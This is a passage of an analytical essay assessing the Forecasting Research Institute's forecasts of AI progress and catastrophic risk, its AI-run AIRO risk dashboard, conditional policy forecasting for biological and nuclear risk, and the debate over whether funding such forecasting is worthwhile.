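The experts look better on AI, but their forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by nearly twice as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may be due as much to general optimism about technology as to better knowledge.

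Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The lack of any link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk is less informative than it sounds. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so people scored well by expecting little change, and their scores are a poor guide to who would notice a large change coming.

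Forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

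FRI's panel, LEAP, should provide a much longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track what people expect of AI. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI completed ten rounds between June 2025 and July 2026. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which was about AI's possible benefits.

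The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the latest results on timelines, from the eighth round in April and May 2026. The question defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

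The ninth round asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI, depending on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

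Experts gave a 62% chance that a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a 70% chance.

It is unclear how far to trust estimates of very small probabilities, because they can depend on the answer format. In a survey FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million. FRI is testing LEAP's questions for effects like this.

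In its scenario question, LEAP asked experts what share of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which FRI at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would. FRI corrected the wording after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out.

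Early signs suggest that the panel is underestimating AI too. In the eighth round, FRI asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, METR put Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With over seven months left in the year, AI had already covered more than four-fifths of the rise the experts expected.

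In 2025 LEAP's median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's AI, Claude. If the chance of a first success were the same each year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% a year, so success in the second year is some evidence against the panel's forecast but doesn't prove it wrong.

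An event that seems to settle a forecasting question may not meet its terms. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's initial release by 2030. Two days after the ninth round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Those models had already been released, so the question remains open.

Ranking LEAP panellists by their scores so far isn't enough to identify the "top AI forecasters". If AI keeps beating expectations, the top scores will go to those who gave the highest numbers, whatever their reasons. The XPT experts' mistakes about hydrogen show how a habit of giving high numbers can fail on other topics. The people FRI picks should therefore have to beat both the other panellists and a simple trend line on questions that weren't used to select them. Even if they do, FRI will still need to show that skill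 over one or two years carries over to ten.

The panel also underrepresents one of the main schools of thought on AI. Rosenberg has been surprised by how few of the panel's experts expect AI to transform society in the way that AI company leaders and many safety researchers do. He admits that this makes it harder to compare the two schools fairly. If the experts who expect gradual change forecast badly, LEAP will have a record of their errors but too few forecasts from the other school to show whether it did better. FRI plans to collect more from that school, but new recruits will have no forecasts from 2025 to check.

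Some evidence from elsewhere favours the missing school. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Experts expected progress to be slower than it was, and superforecasters and the public expected it to be slower still. However, the period was short and favoured optimists, and the forecasts were about what AI could do, so the results are weaker evidence on whether the same leaders are right about catastrophe.

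### Asking AI systems instead

FRI uses ForecastBench to test whether AI systems are good enough to do this work. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions. Nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their probabilities, so the systems cannot have learned them in training. As the questions resolve, FRI calculates the systems' Brier scores and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public.

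The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which pointed to parity in late 2026. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind likely reached it a little early, by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

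The result covers two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come from regularly published series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

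However, the superforecasters had last answered in 2024, and FRI extrapolated from those results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with a human baseline that had not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but FRI lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

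A separate contest with current human forecasters had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. So AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on ordinary short-run questions, regardless of the flaws in FRI's baseline.

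The market questions have another weakness, because forecasters can see the current market price, and no such price exists for a catastrophe in 2050. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including Cassi's best system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as any of them. AI systems can still improve on the market consensus when combined with it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that did so on heavily traded markets, although it did worse than the consensus on its own.

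FRI uses AI systems to forecast questions whose outcomes are distant or can never be observed, and it publishes the results on its AIRO dashboard. It selects the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general AI capability, taking at most one from each model family. Each week, every model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). FRI publishes the median of the four forecasts.

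The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with LEAP's. Their definitions of a catastrophe differ slightly, but both require about a tenth of humanity to die.

| Catastrophe | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
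| Any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models gave higher risk estimates than the experts, especially for the period after 2030. Their estimates also varied. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. All four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic and have access to the same published forecasts and arguments, so their median is much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

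ForecastBench can't show whether 2% or 6% is closer to the truth, because errors of that size barely change Brier scores. If the real chance is 2%, forecasting 6% instead of 2% raises a model's expected score by only 0.0016, less than a tenth of the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025.

AIRO also depends on all three abilities that Alexander listed in November 2026 as still unproven. The first is conditional forecasting, which FRI uses when it asks the models how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than they expect. When the models assumed capabilities at the 75th percentile of their own six-month forecasts, their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually.

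Causal forecasting matters for judging whether a safeguard would lower the risk. An AI system could work through many combinations of background conditions, such as the 1,024 that ten yes-or-no conditions would give. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

The last ability, forecasting AI progress, affects nearly every number on the dashboard. If the models' forecasts of progress are still too low, their risk estimates may be too low as well. The risk estimates could equally be too high if they reflect the fears of the people who write most about the subject. Parity on ForecastBench is a good reason to use AI systems for ordinary questions about the next few months, but it is only a weak reason to prefer AIRO's 6% to LEAP's 2%.

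Some of AIRO's other forecasts will be easier to check. FRI also asks the models about smaller epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If events at the lower thresholds turn out to be much more or less common than the models expected, there will be little reason to trust their forecasts for the largest ones. Another bad sign would be the headline number jumping, without any news to explain it, whenever FRI replaced a model. That could easily happen, because the first four models' forecasts span a fivefold range.

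## Turning forecasts into advice that decision-makers use

A minister who learns that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6% rather than 2% has more reason to worry, but no better idea of what to do. A conditional policy forecast is more useful because it compares the chance of an outcome with and without a given policy. Rosenberg says that, in FRI's experience, these forecasts often help decision-makers most.

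### Measuring what a policy would achieve

In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed judging policies by how far they reduce a risk in absolute terms:

absolute risk reduction = P(harm without the policy) − P(harm with the policy).

They preferred this to relative reduction because halving a risk can achieve very little if the risk is already small. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 removes 0.05 percentage points, but halving a risk of 1 in 100,000 removes only 0.0005. A government can then divide the percentage-point reduction by the policy's cost to compare policies that address quite different threats.

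In their example, one policy costs $1 million and removes 1 percentage point of risk, another costs $100 million and removes 2 points, and a third costs $1 billion and removes 5. The first is by far the most efficient, removing 1 point per million dollars, compared with 0.02 for the second and 0.005 for the third. But a ministry with $100 million to spend on a single policy should choose the second, which removes twice as much risk as the first, unless the extra $99 million could do more good elsewhere.

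### Why ordinary conditional questions mislead

The obvious way to get the two probabilities is to ask how likely the harm is if the government adopts the policy, and how likely if it doesn't. The trouble is that governments often act because things are already going badly. In an invented example, a law halves the risk of an epidemic, and governments are far more likely to pass it when they see danger coming:

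| | Calm conditions | Dangerous conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of these conditions | 80% | 20% |
| Risk without the law | 1% | 6% |
| Risk with the law | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance that the government passes the law | 10% | 80% |

Passing the law regardless of conditions would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, but two correct forecasts together make it look harmful. If the government passes the law, conditions are probably dangerous, and a well-informed forecaster should put the risk at 2.2%. If it doesn't, conditions are probably calm, and the forecaster should put the risk at 1.3%.

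Conditional prediction markets have the same flaw. Traders usually get their money back if the government doesn't adopt the policy, so the price reflects only the circumstances in which it does. Rosenberg adds that markets give people little reason to forecast distant or unlikely events, or to share their reasoning.

Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then have nothing to infer from the decision to adopt it. They also needn't worry about delay, which could make a good carbon tax look useless if governments were expected to introduce it only once Florida was under water. (For finding cruxes, the ordinary question is fine, because there the forecaster wants everything an event would reveal.)

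With this solution, nobody can ever check the answer, because we can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but never both. Karger and colleagues would use reciprocal scoring here. However, they consider the danger of shared mistakes worse for policy forecasts than for explanations, which researchers can test by checking whether they make other people's forecasts more accurate.

### AI and biological risk

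The fullest public example of FRI's policy forecasting is its 2025 study of AI and biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, first without any conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. These are the median expert's answers:

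| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. In that scenario, they reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which means at least 850 fewer expected deaths in the year. A government would still need to know how much the safeguards cost before comparing them with other uses of the money.

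Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This looks at first like a success for conditional forecasting, because although the participants were badly wrong about timing, they had already estimated how much the result would matter. A policymaker could therefore update the forecast immediately from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

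However, a later panel's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some time after August 2025, when FRI had already published the o3 result. The panels differed, and some new respondents may not have known about o3, but the later estimate suggests that 1.5% was a poor guide to what experts would believe once AI passed the test.

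The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people in the internet group and four in the AI group.

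So forecasters had underestimated AI's score on a written test and overestimated how much AI would help people do lab work. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and today's models are much more capable. Still, its result is a reason to doubt that the virology test measured what mattered most for the risk.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group. Parry and colleagues report a median of 0.7% for that case, so even a fivefold effect on laboratory skill would affect these respondents' estimates less than the written test affected the first panel's.

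These revisions also change the case for safeguards. If the risk is really 0.2%, safeguards could remove at most 0.2 percentage points, less than a quarter of the 0.85 points in the 2025 scenario. They might still be worth having, particularly if they are cheap or if newer models prove more useful to novices, but a government that relied on the earlier figure would overestimate their value.

### Nuclear risk

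FRI's nuclear study dealt more explicitly with cause and effect. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. In a second survey, they asked how six policies would change that chance, and told participants to ignore anything that a policy's adoption would reveal about the state of the world. For a treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, participants were to consider that it might reduce the number of weapons, but not that it might be a sign that relations had improved.

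The two most popular policies were a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by mistake. Participants also forecast the odds that governments would adopt each policy, and how a non-profit with $500 million to campaign for it would change those odds.

| | Reduction in risk | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
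|---|---|---|---|
| Network, experts | 0.85 points | 15% | 25% |
| Network, superforecasters | 0.1 points | 10% | 18% |
| Reviews, experts | 0.5 points | 15% | 30% |
| Reviews, superforecasters | 0.1 points | 7% | 10% |

A funder can combine these into a rough estimate of value for money. On the experts' figures, $500 million adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a network that would remove 0.85 points of risk, so it buys an expected reduction of 0.085 points. That is at least 8,500 expected lives, at about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' figures give 0.008 points and about $625,000 a life. (Multiplying medians is crude, and the campaign would take time that the estimates of the policy's effect leave out.)

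Both groups would rank the network first for funding, so a funder could choose among the six policies without settling which group is right about the risk. The funder would have to settle that to choose between spending on nuclear weapons and spending on malaria. Conditional policy forecasts may therefore be more dependable for ranking similar policies than for deciding how much to spend on a problem.

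The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a separate study, partly supports this. It found extraordinary uncertainty in estimates of escalation, which it attributed mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works. It still concluded that forecasting is useful for developing policies to reduce the risk.

### Who has used the forecasts

The best-documented case of FRI affecting a decision is a call by Open Philanthropy for better tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. XPT participants had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and FRI found that progress on those tests explained little of the disagreement about AI risk. The call's public announcement cites XPT, and Rosenberg says FRI learned that these findings had played a role in it.

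Anyone can check the citation, but not whether Open Philanthropy would have issued the funding call anyway. Open Philanthropy also had close ties to FRI. It was FRI's main funder and paid for FRI's work on a forecasting benchmark through the same call.

Citations in official and policy reports are weaker evidence of influence on decisions. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports from RAND, an American policy research organisation, all cite FRI's work. Outsiders can count these citations and see which claims rest on them, but a citation shows only that the writers found the research useful. Presentations are even weaker evidence. FRI and its partner planned to present the nuclear study at an event alongside a United Nations disarmament meeting, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers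 use forecasting?* (2026) describes a June conference session where Tetlock and Karger spoke.

FRI's most important influence may be the hardest to verify. Rosenberg says FRI has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will apply as its models become more capable. He also says it has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. He can't give most of the details because the work is confidential. Outsiders could compare successive versions of a company's published policy with FRI's studies, but a change that matched FRI's findings wouldn't prove that FRI caused it. FRI has shown its case studies to its funders and asked them to assess the value. The funders are therefore best placed to judge its influence, but they had already chosen to fund it.

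### The dispute over funding

In April 2026, someone who had once ranked first on the forecasting platform Manifold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. The critic had also made money on prediction markets and would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. Their main objection was that supporters start with forecasts and ask how these could improve decisions, when they should start with a decision and ask what would improve it.

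Rosenberg replies that this criticism fits older platforms better than FRI. FRI concentrates on policy effects, on longer-run questions that markets handle badly, and on experts whom governments already want to hear from but who rarely use forecasting platforms. The distinction is fair, and the biological study did start from a real policy problem. But Rosenberg concedes a good part of the criticism when he admits that the field still struggles to fit such forecasts to decision-makers' needs.

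The second charge was that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. Charities that distribute malaria nets can point to lives saved, and animal welfare campaigns can point to hens freed from cages. A funder who backs risky projects in the hope of a few large successes should stop funding the ones that fail. The $100 million covers the whole field, and Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to FRI make up less than a fifth of it.

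Rosenberg replied that serious attempts to make forecasting useful to decision-makers had begun only in the last few years. He thinks such work should be compared with that of think tanks and organisations that publish data for general use, whose benefits are real but spread thinly. Governments and donors are spending billions on AI policy, and spending a very small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations to trust seems reasonable to him. FRI's awards of $17.8 million would pay for themselves if they made $1 billion of other spending 1.8% more valuable.

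The critic agreed that diffuse benefits are hard to measure, but not that they are impossible to measure, and asked FRI to estimate how much each decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made it. In another exchange, the critic distrusted calculations that multiply a small percentage by a large number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. My break-even figure has that weakness too. It is the size of improvement needed to break even, and nobody has shown that such an improvement occurred.

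The critic offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the confidential cases. Another participant suggested pooling such cases across organisations and roughly estimating their value. Either would be better than asking the public to take FRI's word for it, though the public would still have to trust a critic who couldn't publish the details.

The critic also warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. The warning applies to Rosenberg, who declared his interest at the start, and to the funders who assess FRI's impact. It is a reason to give more weight to evidence that people outside FRI can inspect, though it doesn't show that Rosenberg's claims are false.

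Another commenter doubted that the AI companies would have behaved differently without FRI, and suggested that its advice might have made their policies worse, since superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI so low. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. This answers the worry about extinction forecasts reasonably well, but it doesn't address what the companies would have done without FRI.

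The founder of two companies that have run forecasting projects for more than 150 organisations since 2006 said that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the predictions were too inaccurate. Acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder still believes in forecasting, but now puts forecasts inside a broader analysis of a few plausible futures, and wants funders to study agreements in which leaders commit in advance to how a forecast will change their decision. These are one businessperson's recollections, but if they are typical, more accurate forecasts alone will change few decisions.

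### The trial nobody has reported

Karger and colleagues estimated what their methods might achieve. They imagined a 10% risk of extinction, which a policymaker relying on a trusted expert would reduce to 8%. Better forecasts, questions, explanations and policy estimates would multiply that 2-point reduction by 1.3, 1.1, 1.25 and 1.2 respectively, bringing it to 4.3 points and leaving a risk of 5.7%. They called these numbers guesswork. Funders would most like to know how much forecasts improve a policymaker's chance of choosing the right policy, a figure Karger and colleagues called the "ultimate elusive metric".

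They proposed one direct test, in which researchers would randomly assign policymakers to see forecasts on either carefully chosen sets of questions or miscellaneous questions from public websites, and compare how quickly the two groups changed their views. There is no public sign that FRI has run this trial. In the April 2026 discussion, an academic involved in a forecasting platform for social scientists knew of no randomised trials that could help estimate forecasting's impact, but was working on one.

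Even the 2022 design would measure only whether policymakers changed their minds. A minister persuaded by the 1.5% figure for biological risk would have counted as a success, although the next panel put the risk at 0.3%.
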